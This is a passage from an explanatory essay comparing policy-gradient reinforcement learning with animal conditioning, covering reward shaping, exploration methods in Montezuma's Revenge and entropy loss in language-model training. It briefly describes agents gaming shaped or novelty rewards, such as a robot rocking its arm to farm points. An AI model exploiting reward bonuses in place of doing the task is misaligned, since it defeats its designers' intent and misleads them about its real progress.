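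The example works because one parameter controls the probability of every number. Moving the mean from 0 to 1 makes numbers of 5 or above about 110 times as likely, even if the policy has never drawn one. If each range of numbers had its own logit, like the arms of the bandit, rewarding numbers between 1 and 2 would make that range more likely and tend to make the rest less likely, so small steps would not lead to larger numbers. Skinner gave a similar explanation for why training one action often strengthens another. The two actions share elements, such as the use of the same muscles, and reinforcement strengthens those elements wherever they occur. He thought the effect seems puzzling only because we divide behavior into separate units and expect the animal's behavior to follow those divisions.

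Shaping also requires each step to earn a larger reward than the last. If the reward equaled the number drawn, except that it was zero between 2 and 5, the mean would settle near 1.5. Only about one draw in 4,600 would then be 5 or above, too few to move the mean past the gap.

### Bonuses for partial progress

Programmers imitate the trainer by adding bonuses for partial progress, a technique called reward shaping. A poorly designed bonus can teach the policy to collect the bonus instead of doing the task. Suppose the sorting robot earns a point whenever its arm moves a step closer to the right bin and loses nothing when it moves away. It can then earn points indefinitely by moving its arm back and forth, and it would stop earning them if it dropped the bottle into the bin.

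Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a form of bonus that prevents this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every situation s a potential Φ(s), in this case minus the number of steps left to the bin. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If the discount factor γ is 1, a step closer earns a point and a step back costs a point, so rocking earns nothing. Over a whole run from s₀ to s_T, all the intermediate potentials cancel:

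$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential at the end of a run is always zero, every run from the same starting point gets the same total bonus, so the bonus can't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of bonus can change which policy is best in some environments.

This safety makes the bonus useless for some policy-gradient methods. REINFORCE and GRPO give each run a single score, so a bonus that is the same for all runs disappears when the algorithm subtracts the baseline. PPO can benefit because its critic lets it score an action partly by the next few steps. The bonus favors moving toward the bin before the critic has learned much, but it cancels out once the critic predicts it accurately.

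Skinner's method offers no such guarantee. Food for turning toward the spot makes turning the best thing to do, and the trainer avoids this problem by soon withdrawing the food. Networks can also learn in stages. *Flexible Shaping* (Krueger and Dayan, 2009) trained a simulated network on a memory task with nested rules. The network learned faster when it was taught the parts first, and the advantage grew with the task's complexity.

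A curriculum that starts with easier problems gives a language model more informative groups of answers to learn from. In groups of 64 answers, about 6 percent are informative when the model's success rate is one in a thousand, and 99.9 percent are when it is one in ten. The skill then has to carry over from easy problems to hard ones, which shared weights make possible but don't guarantee.

### Rats that learned a maze without food

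In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group always found food at the end, a second never did, and a third found it only from day 11. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* reports that by day 12 the third group did as well as the first. Ormrod (2008) adds that it surpassed the first group. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the layout without a reward and used this knowledge only when they had a reason to. Psychologists call this latent learning.

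REINFORCE can't do this, because after ten runs with a reward of zero, every advantage has been zero and the weights haven't changed. The first rewarded run would make all its turns more likely, including the wrong ones. The unrewarded rats also improved somewhat, so perhaps something other than food was rewarding them, such as getting out of the maze. But that wouldn't easily explain the sudden improvement after a single meal.

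The counterpart in language models comes from pretraining, which teaches a model a great deal without any reward. Reinforcement learning can then bring out abilities that the model seldom used before. A large change in behavior after a few rewards therefore doesn't show that those rewards taught the behavior from scratch.

Tolman and Honzik's result also counts against Skinner's view that a history of rewards is enough to explain behavior. The rats seem to have used knowledge of the maze to get food, which is close to having a goal. A policy-gradient learner could behave like this too if it already had such knowledge and a way to use it, but the update rule doesn't supply either in advance.

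### Pigeons that pecked away their own food

Fifteen years after Skinner's textbook, Brown and Jenkins showed that pigeons will peck a lighted key without any shaping. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (Lewon and Domjan, 2026) describes the experiment. A key lit up, and then grain arrived whatever the bird did. Within 160 trials, 68 of 70 pigeons pecked the key, most of them for the first time between trials 20 and 40. Accidental reinforcement can't explain a first peck, because there was no earlier peck to reinforce. Control pigeons, for which the light did not come just before the food, did not reliably start pecking.

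This effect, called autoshaping, is a case of Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal starts to respond to a signal because it predicts something important. Williams and Williams then lit the key for six seconds and gave grain only if the bird did not peck. All ten birds trained this way from the start still began to peck, and nine kept pecking. Birds that had first received food for pecking continued for more than 1,000 trials under the new rule, at only slightly lower rates.

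Policy-gradient training has no counterpart to this. Under the second rule, a peck scores 0 and anything else scores 1, so the updates would make pecking rarer. A policy that already pecked on every trial would get no reward and no information about the alternative, but the updates would not have led it to peck every time.

Skinner had also fed pigeons at fixed intervals, whatever they did, and most of them developed an odd habit, such as turning in circles. He called these habits superstitions and thought that food had happened to follow a movement and strengthened it. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) doubt that such accidents explain all of this behavior, but they certainly could produce similar habits in some policy-gradient algorithms. If it earned the same reward whatever it did, the simple form of REINFORCE that always settles on one of two actions would still settle on one, at random,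 because each action it happened to take would be reinforced. Subtracting the average reward prevents this by making every advantage zero.

### The Brelands' misbehaving animals

Skinner wrote that the bowling pigeon so impressed Keller Breland that he "gave up a promising career in psychology" to train animals commercially (B. F. Skinner Foundation, *Cumulative Record. Chapter 11*, 2022). He and Marian Breland conditioned more than 6,000 animals of 38 species for shows, zoos and advertisements. Their first report was optimistic, but ten years later *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) described a pattern of failures.

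Trainers had taught pigs to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five coins for one portion of food. At first the pigs worked quickly. After weeks or months they began to drop the coins, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and no longer got enough to eat in a day. Making the pigs hungrier made things worse. A raccoon that had to put two coins in a box instead rubbed them together, sometimes for minutes, and did this more and more even though it earned nothing.

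Breland and Breland called this instinctive drift. Pigs root for food and raccoons rub and wash it, and the Brelands thought these strong instincts gradually displaced the trained behavior. Staddon and Simmelhag consider the process closer to Pavlovian conditioning than to learning from consequences. Perhaps the coin had become a signal for food, and the pig had begun to treat it as food.

An ordinary policy-gradient update would work against the pig's habit. If rewards count 1 percent less for each second of delay, food after 30 seconds keeps 74 percent of its value and food after ten minutes keeps about 0.2 percent, so quick deliveries would have a much higher advantage. Language models also have strong tendencies from pretraining, and GRPO's original penalty for moving away from a reference model pulls the policy back toward them. That penalty might keep a model clumsy, but it gives no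 reason to expect a model that has learned to do a task neatly to get worse after weeks of success.

Another of the Brelands' cases fits policy-gradient training better. They trained chickens to pull a loop that swung a small bat, and fed them if the ball reached the back fence. A cage kept the chickens off the toy baseball field. When the Brelands removed the cage to take photographs, the chickens jumped onto the field and chased the ball, pecking it in every direction. They had never had access to the ball in training, so they had never chased it there, with or without a reward. The chasing came from tendencies the birds already had, and it appeared in a situation that training had not included. A pretrained model might surprise its developers in the same way, though its tendencies would come from the text it learned from rather than from evolution.

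### When the food stops

When pecking no longer brings food, a pigeon pecks less and also does other things. Skinner describes it turning away from the key, cooing and flapping its wings, then returning to peck and becoming agitated again, so that its rate of pecking rises and falls. These other movements may help a trainer who has just raised the standard for a reward, since one of them may be closer to the desired behavior.

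Plain GRPO learns nothing from groups in which every answer fails, so a behavior that used to be rewarded stays as likely as before. Even with a baseline still set to the old reward, every action has the same negative advantage, so the updates to the logits cancel out on average. For the old behavior to decline, another behavior has to score better, or the algorithm needs another term. An entropy bonus makes an unrewarded policy more varied, and a penalty for leaving the starting model returns it to that model's behavior, but neither produces the cycles of agitation seen in the pigeon.

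Animals also differ in how long they keep responding without food. After occasional rewards, a pigeon may peck as many as 10,000 times before it more or less stops. Skinner stressed that predicting this requires knowing the history of rewards as well as the current probability of the action. In the three-armed bandit, by contrast, two policies with the same current probabilities change identically after the same draw and advantage, whatever rewards produced those probabilities.

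## Montezuma's Revenge and rewards for exploring

Shaping works when a trainer can reward small steps toward the goal, but the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge gives no points for them. The player guides a character through rooms full of traps, and the first points come from a key in the first room. To get it, the character has to go down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder.

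Salimans and Chen (2018) point out in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* that the chance of getting the key by luck is the product of the chances of passing each of the five stages needed to reach it. If each stage had a one-in-ten chance, one attempt in 100,000 would succeed. In the actual game, random actions earn a reward about once in half a million steps. Until that happens, every advantage is zero, so policy-gradient updates don't change the policy.

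As in Turner's StarCraft example, the number of attempts needed to succeed by chance grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. Salimans and Chen illustrate this with a walk along a cliff, where at each step one action leads forward and the other leads over the edge.

Early deep reinforcement learning programs scored almost nothing on Montezuma's Revenge. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that DQN, which combines Q-learning with a deep network, got 0 points, the same as random play, while a human got 4,753. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports scores between 41 and 67 for A3C, a policy-gradient method. By 2020 a program had passed the human world record, and the methods that raised scores show what changes when designers work directly on which behaviors a program samples.

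### The entropy bonus

One long-standing remedy is the entropy bonus. The entropy of a policy measures how widely it spreads its probability:

$$H = -\sum_k P_k \ln P_k$$

Entropy is zero if the policy always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. With the bonus, training raises the average reward plus λH, where the weight λ sets the size of the bonus. The bonus changes each logit by

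$$\Delta z_j = -\eta\,\lambda\,P_j\,(\ln P_j + H)$$

In the three-armed bandit with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.358. With a weight of 0.1 and a learning rate of 1, the entropy bonus changes the three logits by −0.0227, +0.0185 and +0.0042. The bonus doesn't depend on rewards, so arm 3's logit rises by 0.0042 whether it is the best arm or the worst. Arm 2's logit rises more than four times as much, even though arm 2 gives no reward. The bonus still helps here, because it keeps arm 3's probability almost exactly at 1 percent after one exact gradient step that would otherwise lower it to 0.977 percent.

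The bonus's effect depends on its weight, λ. The policy that maximizes reward plus bonus gives each arm a probability proportional to e^(r/λ), where r is the arm's reward. With a weight of 0.1, that policy draws the best arm 99.3 percent of the time. With a weight of 1, it draws the best arm only 51 percent of the time and the worthless arm 19 percent. The bonus does little for very rare actions. If an action has a probability of one in a million, a weight of 0.1 raises its logit by only about 0.000001 per step.

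Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) write in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* that A3C needs an entropy bonus to produce any sensible results. But the bonus rewards randomness at each time step separately, and random button presses rarely produce a climb down a ladder followed by a well-timed jump.

### Counting unfamiliar screens

Curiosity methods direct exploration by adding a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. In a small game, a program could count its visits to each situation and give a smaller reward with every visit. Counting fails on Atari because exactly the same screen rarely appears twice, so nearly every count would be zero.

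Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with an estimate, the pseudo-count. Their program trains a model that gives every screen a probability, based on the screens seen so far. When the agent reaches a screen, the program notes its probability ρ, trains the model on it once, and notes the new probability ρ′. A large rise means that the screen was unfamiliar. The pseudo-count and the bonus are

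$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}, \qquad \text{bonus} = \frac{0.05}{\sqrt{\hat N + 0.01}}$$

If the model's probability for a screen rises from 0.001 to 0.002, the pseudo-count is about 1 and the bonus about 0.05. If it rises only to 0.00101, the pseudo-count is about 100 and the bonus about 0.005. A completely new screen gets a bonus of 0.5. Training on one screen also raises the model's probability for similar screens, so they become more familiar too.

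The agent has to reach a new room by chance before it gets the bonus. The update then makes the actions that led there more likely, and from there the agent can reach the next room by chance. The bonus for a room shrinks as the room becomes familiar, so the agent must reach less familiar rooms to earn the same bonus, without a trainer having to change the reward. Within 50 million frames, a Q-learning agent with this bonus regularly passed through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run later scored 6,600 points. The bonus also helped a policy-gradient method. Across 60 Atari games, plain A3C failed to do much better than random play in 15, compared with 10 for A3C with the bonus.

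Psychologists had already shown that animals respond to rewards for variety. In 1985 Suzanne Page and Allen Neuringer gave pigeons food for sequences of eight pecks on two keys. In the strictest version, the pigeons got food only if the sequence differed from each of the last 50. Their sequences became highly varied. When they got food just as often regardless of the sequence, they varied much less, so the variety came from the rule and not only from occasional failures to get food. A bird that chose at random among the 256 possible sequences would get food on about 82 percent of trials. A policy-gradient learner with the same reward could also learn to be random, because any sequence it kept repeating would soon stop earning rewards.

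### Random network distillation and the noisy television

Another way to measure unfamiliarity is to train a network to predict something and use its error as the bonus. Many early versions predicted the next screen from the current screen and the agent's action. These versions have the "noisy television" problem, in which an agent may stay forever in front of a television showing static because the static never becomes predictable.

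Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) designed the method in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* to avoid this. It uses two networks besides the policy:

1. The target network starts with random weights that never change. It turns each screen into a list of numbers with no particular meaning.
2. The predictor network trains on the screens the agent reaches, learning to output the same numbers as the target.
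3. The predictor's error on a screen is the bonus for reaching it.
4. PPO trains the policy on the game's rewards and the bonuses together.

The predictor does well on screens like those it has trained on and badly on unfamiliar ones. The correct answer depends only on the current screen, so chance events in the game don't make it unpredictable.

The method averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 2,497 for PPO without a bonus. A similar agent with a bonus for failing to predict the next screen got only 400 and ended up going back and forth between two rooms. The test setup sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so near a doorway the agent couldn't reliably predict which room the next screen would show, and it kept earning the bonus there.

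PPO scored 2,497 points without a bonus, which shows that finding the first key was only part of the difficulty. Burda and colleagues note that even a random agent finds it every few hundred thousand steps, and modern runs are long enough for that to happen many times. The bonus helped agents explore the rooms beyond. In a separate test, agents trained only on the bonus, with no information about the game's score, still found more than half the rooms.

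Novelty can be a poor guide to what is useful, though. Once the agent had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because it had rarely experienced such danger. It also seldom completed the first level, which has four keys and six doors. Each key opens only one door, and the last room lies behind two doors, so the player must save two keys by leaving two easier doors closed. Opening the easier doors gave an immediate reward, the bonus for saving keys was too small to compensate, and the agent only rarely found the right plan by chance.

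Count-based bonuses can also draw an agent to noise. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) describe a machine with a display of random digits and colors and an alarm that may or may not ring one day. At startup, the agent must permanently choose one of two modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns the display off. Play keeps the display running but doesn't reveal whether the alarm will ring. The agent already knows the rules behind the display, so watching it teaches the agent nothing. But over any period of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximizes a count-based bonus chooses play, because the display shows a greater variety of symbols. Every policy that maximizes a standard reward for surprise also chooses play. A reward for the total reduction in uncertainty about the machine avoids this error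 if there are finitely many possibilities. These are proofs about ideal policies, and a real learner might behave differently.

### Returning before exploring

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argue in *First return, then explore* that agents with curiosity bonuses have two further problems. They lose track of promising places once the bonus there has faded, and their own random actions often kill them on the way back. Their program, Go-Explore, keeps a list of places and repeats this cycle:

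1. Pick a place from the list, with a preference for promising ones.
2. Return there directly by loading a saved state of the game.
3. Take 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95 percent of the time so that the character keeps moving in one direction.
4. Add any new places to the list, along with the actions that led to them. If the program has found a better route to a known place, replace the old one.

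A "place" is a group of screens that look alike after the program shrinks them and removes the color. If each of five stages has a one-in-ten chance of success, an agent that starts over after every failure needs about 100,000 attempts to finish, while one that saves its progress after each stage needs about 50.

This search produces only recordings of successful runs, which fail when replayed as soon as the game departs from them. Go-Explore therefore trains a policy with a version of Salimans and Chen's method. The agent starts near the end of a recorded run, where one or two correct actions earn a reward, and is trained with PPO or a similar algorithm. Once it succeeds often enough, the start moves to an earlier point in the run. In the cliff walk, this makes the time needed to learn grow with the square of the number of steps instead of exponentially.

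The resulting policies averaged 43,791 points, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method tested under comparable conditions. When Ecoffet and colleagues defined places by room, position, level and keys held, the average rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. A third version returned to places with a policy trained by PPO instead of using saved states. Sampling actions from that policy led to over four times as many new places as taking random actions.

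| Year | Method | Points in Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | DQN | 0 |
| 2016 | A3C | 41 to 67 |
| 2016 | Q-learning with pseudo-count bonus | 6,600 in one run |
| 2018 | PPO without a bonus | 2,497 |
| 2018 | PPO with random network distillation | 8,152 |
| 2018 | PPO started from points in a human's recorded run | 74,500, or about 10,000 with randomly repeated actions |
| 2020 | Go-Explore | 43,791 |
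| 2020 | Go-Explore returning by policy, with game-specific places | 97,728 |
| 2020 | Go-Explore with saved states and game-specific places | 1,731,645 |

The test conditions varied, so small differences in the table mean little.

In a cleaner comparison, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, and it got a reward only for complete success. PPO trained for a billion frames without receiving a reward, and adding a count-based bonus didn't produce one either. Go-Explore found successful runs quickly, and the policies trained on them were reliable in 99 percent of cases.

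### Loss of entropy in language models

A language model starts reinforcement learning with far more useful behaviors than an Atari agent, but its output tends to become less varied during training, partly because training lowers the probability of rare tokens, as described earlier. Entropy collapse is a steep fall in the randomness of the model's token choices. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes it mainly to tokens with positive advantages.

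PPO's limit on step size causes some of the loss of entropy. If the limit is 20 percent, a token with a probability of 1 percent can rise only to 1.2 percent on one batch, while a token at 90 percent can rise to 100 without reaching the limit. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that in training on mathematics, removing the upper limit increased entropy and removing the lower limit decreased it. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit to keep entropy from falling.

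Simpler remedies have had mixed results. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes token choices more random, delays entropy collapse but doesn't prevent it, according to work described in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025). In an experiment in *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), an ordinary entropy bonus kept entropy higher, but after step 1,500 entropy shot up and training became unstable.

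It is also unclear how much entropy a model needs. *No Free Lunch* (2025) cites an empirical formula by Cui and colleagues, R = −a·e^H + b, in which performance R rises as entropy H falls, with a and b fitted to the data. If the formula held everywhere, a model could improve only by losing entropy, and would stop improving when it had none left. But *Revisiting Entropy* found that performance could keep improving without a loss of entropy. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six methods and found no stable relation between entropy and accuracy. One method drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its models still solved 61 and 71 percent of a set of mathematics problems.

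Yu and colleagues explain this by separating kinds of variety. Entropy was higher in wrong answers than in right ones, so some of the variety that training removes is in mistakes, and some is in wording. For exploration, the important loss is in the number of different solution strategies, which they measure by grouping correct answers by strategy and taking e to the power of the entropy over groups. A model that splits its correct answers evenly between two strategies scores 2, and one that splits them 90 to 10 scores about 1.4. This number fell in every trained model for which they could report it. The study used one training run per setting, so its rankings of methods are tentative.

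### Random words and whole strategies

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that, in the usual training methods, a language model explores mainly by sampling tokens at random, but the successes it needs are rare, coherent answers that take many steps. Suppose a new strategy requires 20 particular words, each with a probability of 1 percent. The probability of writing all of them is 10⁻⁴⁰. Adding randomness to double each word's probability makes the strategy about a million times as likely, but at 10⁻³⁴ the model would still almost certainly never sample it. The added randomness also makes unsuitable words more likely. If each word has a 1 percent chance of being unsuitable, a 500-word answer has less than a 1 percent chance of containing none.

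Randomness helps more when a strategy depends on a single choice. A model that knows how to prove something by contradiction may only need to begin with "Suppose not," and the rest of the proof is then likely to follow. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small minority of uncertain tokens acted as choices like this and produced most of the gains from training. Randomness can therefore revive a strategy the model can already carry out, but it seldom puts together one the model can't.

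### Bonuses for unusual correct answers

Several recent methods give a bonus to whole answers instead of single words. Rewarding novelty alone risks the noisy-television problem, since a model can produce endless new nonsense. *ExTra* (2026) therefore compares each answer with earlier ones and rewards novelty only if the answer is correct. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) also restricts its bonus to correct answers, and scores novelty by how improbable the answer's tokens are under a frozen copy of the starting model. Using the current model instead would change the standard during training.

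The Atari bonuses rewarded an agent for reaching a new room long before it scored any points, so they could lead it to its first success. A bonus restricted to correct answers gives no reward until the model has solved the problem, so it can keep the model from losing a rare solution but can't lead it to the first one.

Methods that give more weight to rare successes also need at least one success to learn from. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces MaxRL, which divides each answer's advantage by the group's success rate, whereas GRPO divides it by the standard deviation. If half of 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1 under either method. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.9 under GRPO and 15 under MaxRL. If none is correct, MaxRL makes no update.

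Tajwar and colleagues trained two language models and tested them on four sets of mathematics problems. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. With many attempts per problem, GRPO did markedly worse than the starting model, while MaxRL beat both in seven of the eight comparisons. *The Tail and the Judge* (Ramasubramanian, 2026) extends the idea to graded scores and reports that maze-solving policies went from almost no successes to solving most mazes by the best route. The method still needs a few initial successes to strengthen.

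A novelty bonus can also damage abilities that the reward doesn't measure. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (Punjwani and Goldblum, 2026) added random network distillation to DAPO, with the bonus again limited to correct answers. The model's answers became more varied, but its mathematics got slightly worse and its scores on tests of general ability fell. A model could forget most of what it knows about history and still score well on mathematics, so a reward for correct mathematics wouldn't push it to relearn the history.

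The proposed solution is to train two copies of the model, an explorer and a student. The explorer gets the novelty bonus. A filter keeps at most 500 of its correct, complete answers, and the student imitates those before training with an ordinary reward for correctness. In tests with three small models, the students did better at mathematics than models trained with DAPO for four times as many steps, and avoided the loss of general ability.

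### Deciding what the policy samples

Punjwani and Goldblum write that reinforcement learning "can only reinforce what the model samples," and none of these methods contradicts this. An entropy bonus changes the probabilities of untried actions but provides no information about their rewards. A curiosity bonus is another reward, which the agent earns only by reaching a new situation.

The failures support the claim that policy-gradient training reinforces only behaviors the policy samples. PPO never learned to use the robot arm because it never sampled a success, and the curiosity agent seldom completed the first level because it seldom saved its keys. But PPO learned much more of Montezuma's Revenge with a curiosity bonus than without one, so predicting what training will produce requires considering both the bonus and the starting policy. With Go-Explore or a separate explorer, even the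 policy's own early samples are a poor guide, because a different process finds the behavior. The policy then learns it by imitation or by training from starting points from which it can succeed.

Developers therefore have some control over which behaviors training can reinforce, but that control is imprecise. A bonus for unfamiliar screens led the same agent both to explore new rooms and to jump over a skull again and again. Its designers discovered the jumping by watching it play.

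## A key-and-chest puzzle that counts the successes training needs

A single success gives a policy-gradient update something to reinforce, but it may not change the policy permanently. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues measured how many successes a small language model needs before it learns a rare action. They wrote all of the model's training data, so they controlled how often it initially tried that action.

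### The puzzle

Each game takes place in a room described in text. One to three obstacles block the exit, and two tools lie beside each obstacle. For example, a locked chest comes with a key and a hammer. The player takes tools, uses them on obstacles and leaves once the exit is clear.

Normally the key opens the chest 80 percent of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a changed game the key never works and the hammer always does. Every failure produces the same word, "nothing," so the player can't tell a jammed key from a changed chest. If a share ν of chests have changed, the probability that this is one of them after k failures with the key is

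$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^{k}}$$

With 5 percent of chests changed, π rises to 21 percent after one failure, 57 percent after two and 87 percent after three. On the last possible try, the hammer works with probability π and the key with probability 0.8 × (1 − π), so the hammer is better once π passes 44 percent. The best player therefore tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer.

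The models had 10.7 million parameters and learned from scratch on 9 million games, each seen once. The games were generated by a scripted player that switched to the hammer with probability π(k). The models copied this player closely, choosing the hammer 56 percent of the time after two failures. GRPO training then made them more decisive. The probability of switching fell from 22 to 10 percent after one failure, when the key was still the better choice, and rose from 56 to 77 percent after two. Training therefore didn't simply strengthen the use of the key, even though the key earned most of the rewards.

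To make the switch rare, the researchers gave most of the games to a second scripted player, who tried the default tool four times before switching. By varying the mix of players, they set how often the training games showed a switch after two failures, from 1 in 23 decisions to 1 in 23,000. They tested nine pairs of obstacle and default tool, which they call rules. The second player was just as slow to switch on the 30 other rules in the games, so the general habit of switching early became equally rare.

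### Groups without a winner

A standard run had 200 updates. Each update used 512 attempts, divided into groups of 4, 16 or 64 attempts at the same problem. An attempt scored 1 if the model left the room within a step limit and 0 otherwise, and its advantage was its score minus its group's mean score.

If all four attempts at a changed chest stick with the key, every score equals the group's mean, so the group adds nothing to the update. If one attempt uses the hammer and wins, the mean is 0.25, which gives the winner an advantage of +0.75 and the others −0.25 each. Both the positive and the negative advantages make the hammer more likely. But 95 percent of the chests are normal, and when a group there mixes wins and losses, the update tends to make staying with the key more likely.

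*DAPO* (2025) describes a common remedy, dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose attempts all fail or all succeed and samples more groups until the batch is full. Each update then uses only informative groups, but the model still has to produce the successes. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, it takes an average of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts to get at least one success and one failure on a problem. That is about 10 attempts if p is 10 percent and about 1,000 if it is 0.1 percent.

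### About 35 successful groups

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues counted a rule as learned if the probability of switching after two or three failures rose by more than 5 percentage points, beyond measurement noise. A run "took off" if it learned more than half of the nine rules. When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 decisions in the training games, 21 of 30 runs took off. When it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of the 90 runs took off, and the switch's already small probability fell by between a quarter and a half.

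The best predictor of whether a run would take off was the number of groups expected to contain at least one winning switch. Before training, the researchers measured q, the starting model's chance of switching after two or three failures and then winning, for each problem in the run. If the run presents each problem r times to a group of N attempts, the expected number of successful groups is

$$D = \sum_i r\,\bigl(1-(1-q_i)^N\bigr)$$

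With q at 2 percent and groups of four, for example, 7.8 percent of groups succeed, so 35 successes take about 450 groups. A curve fitted to 400 runs gives the chance of taking off:

$$P(\text{take-off}) = 1-\exp\bigl(-e^{-5.75+3.47\log_{10}D}\bigr)$$

This is about 10 percent for 10 successful groups, 50 percent for 35 and 90 percent for 80.

The count explains the failures at 1 in 232. With four or eight times the standard budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch, and the curve had predicted 15.1. For a switch ten times rarer, the curve predicts that a run would need about 40 times the budget to have an even chance of learning it. So the 90 failures showed only that the runs were too short, not that the switch couldn't be learned.

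The count also explains why large groups did badly. With groups of 256, a run made the same 102,400 attempts but covered only 400 problems. About 20 of those would have had changed chests, and only half of those 20 left time within the step limit to switch after two failures, so at most about ten groups could succeed. One of ten runs took off. When each run went through the same 400 problems eight times, all ten took off.

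It is less clear why training depends on the number of groups with a winner rather than the number of winning attempts. The researchers argue that a second winner in a group adds little because the group already favors the hammer. But two winners among 256 attempts each have an advantage of about 0.99, so they contribute nearly twice as much to the gradient as one. The optimizer, AdamW, may dampen this difference because it scales its steps to the recent size of the gradients. Yet counting groups also predicted better than counting attempts under plain gradient descent, which lacks this adjustment.

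Successes also make further successes more likely. With the number of groups held constant, training took off more often when it repeated a smaller set of problems, rising from 6 of 10 runs when each problem appeared once to 10 of 10 when each appeared 32 times. After 100 updates in runs where each problem appeared eight times, the chance of a winning switch had grown about sixfold on practiced problems and 2.5-fold on new ones. Restarting from the original model loses this progress. One long run took off for 9 of 10 starting models, but when the researchers split the same budget into eight short runs, at least one of the eight took off for only 3 of the 10 models.

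### Learning a switch without trying it

Of the 210 runs on the standard budget, 138 learned no rule, 53 learned all nine and only 19 learned between one and eight. In one run, as mentioned earlier, the probability of switching rose by 93 percentage points on a rule where the model had never tried the alternative tool. In general, how often the model had tried the switch at a particular decision barely predicted whether that decision would improve, and whether the run had taken off predicted it much better.

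This is evidence against a strict reach claim about particular actions, though not against one about the general skill of switching after a failure. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues haven't looked inside the networks, but parameter sharing is a simple possible explanation.

Suppose the policy takes action a in situation s with advantage A. REINFORCE changes the weights by η A ∇ log π(a|s). For a small step, the effect on another action a′ in another situation s′ is approximately

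$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(a'\mid s') \;\approx\; \eta\,A\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

The dot product of the two gradients is positive if the weight changes that make *a* more likely also make *a′* more likely, and negative if they make *a′* less likely. It is zero if the two situations use separate weights, as in a table. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) derives a version for language models that adds up the effects of every token in every sampled response.

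Suppose a model computes its logit for switching by adding up weights. One weight applies whenever the default tool has failed twice, and each type of obstacle also has its own weight. If an update adds 1 to the shared weight and 1 to the chest's own weight, the chest's logit rises by 2 and an ice wall's logit rises by 1. This multiplies the odds of switching at the ice wall by e, so a probability of 1 percent would rise to about 2.7 percent.

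If each of the other eight rules gets one such update, the shared weight rises by 8, and the probability of switching at the ice wall reaches about 97 percent without any attempts there. Those eight rules each gain 9 and reach about 99 percent. A run with no successes leaves all of these probabilities unchanged. This toy model reproduces the all-or-nothing pattern, though a real network is more complicated.

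The claim about updates still holds. The model never tried the alternative tool on that rule, so the updates would have raised the tool's probability just as much if it had been useless there. Generalization can spread a mistake or a reward exploit as easily as a useful skill.

### Overlap in larger models

Tomihari measured how similar a language model's internal features are across different prompts and responses, using two models of about 3 billion parameters each. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in the other. When features are this similar, part of each update favors the sampled token regardless of context, so a rewarded token can become more likely where it doesn't belong.

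Overlap is also related to transfer between tasks. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports training a separate policy for each of ten simulated robot tasks. If training on two tasks moved the weights in similar directions, those tasks tended to benefit from the same policies, with an average correlation of 0.50.

Where overlap is low, successes may not help much. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) trained three small models on mathematics problems and examined the problems that a model at first solved less than 10 percent of the time. Even when the model produced correct answers to these problems during training, about half of them stayed below 10 percent. For one model, they replayed old successes so that every group of eight answers contained exactly one correct answer, but the gap between learned and unlearned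 problems remained. Using groups of 64 didn't close the gap either.

Correct answers to the unlearned problems produced gradients that overlapped little with those from other problems. Many of these answers came from bad reasoning. In one, the model mistook a solid for a square but still got the right volume. Reinforcing that answer strengthens steps that are unlikely to work elsewhere. Practice problems that required the same strategy helped little, because similar-looking problems can have very different gradients.

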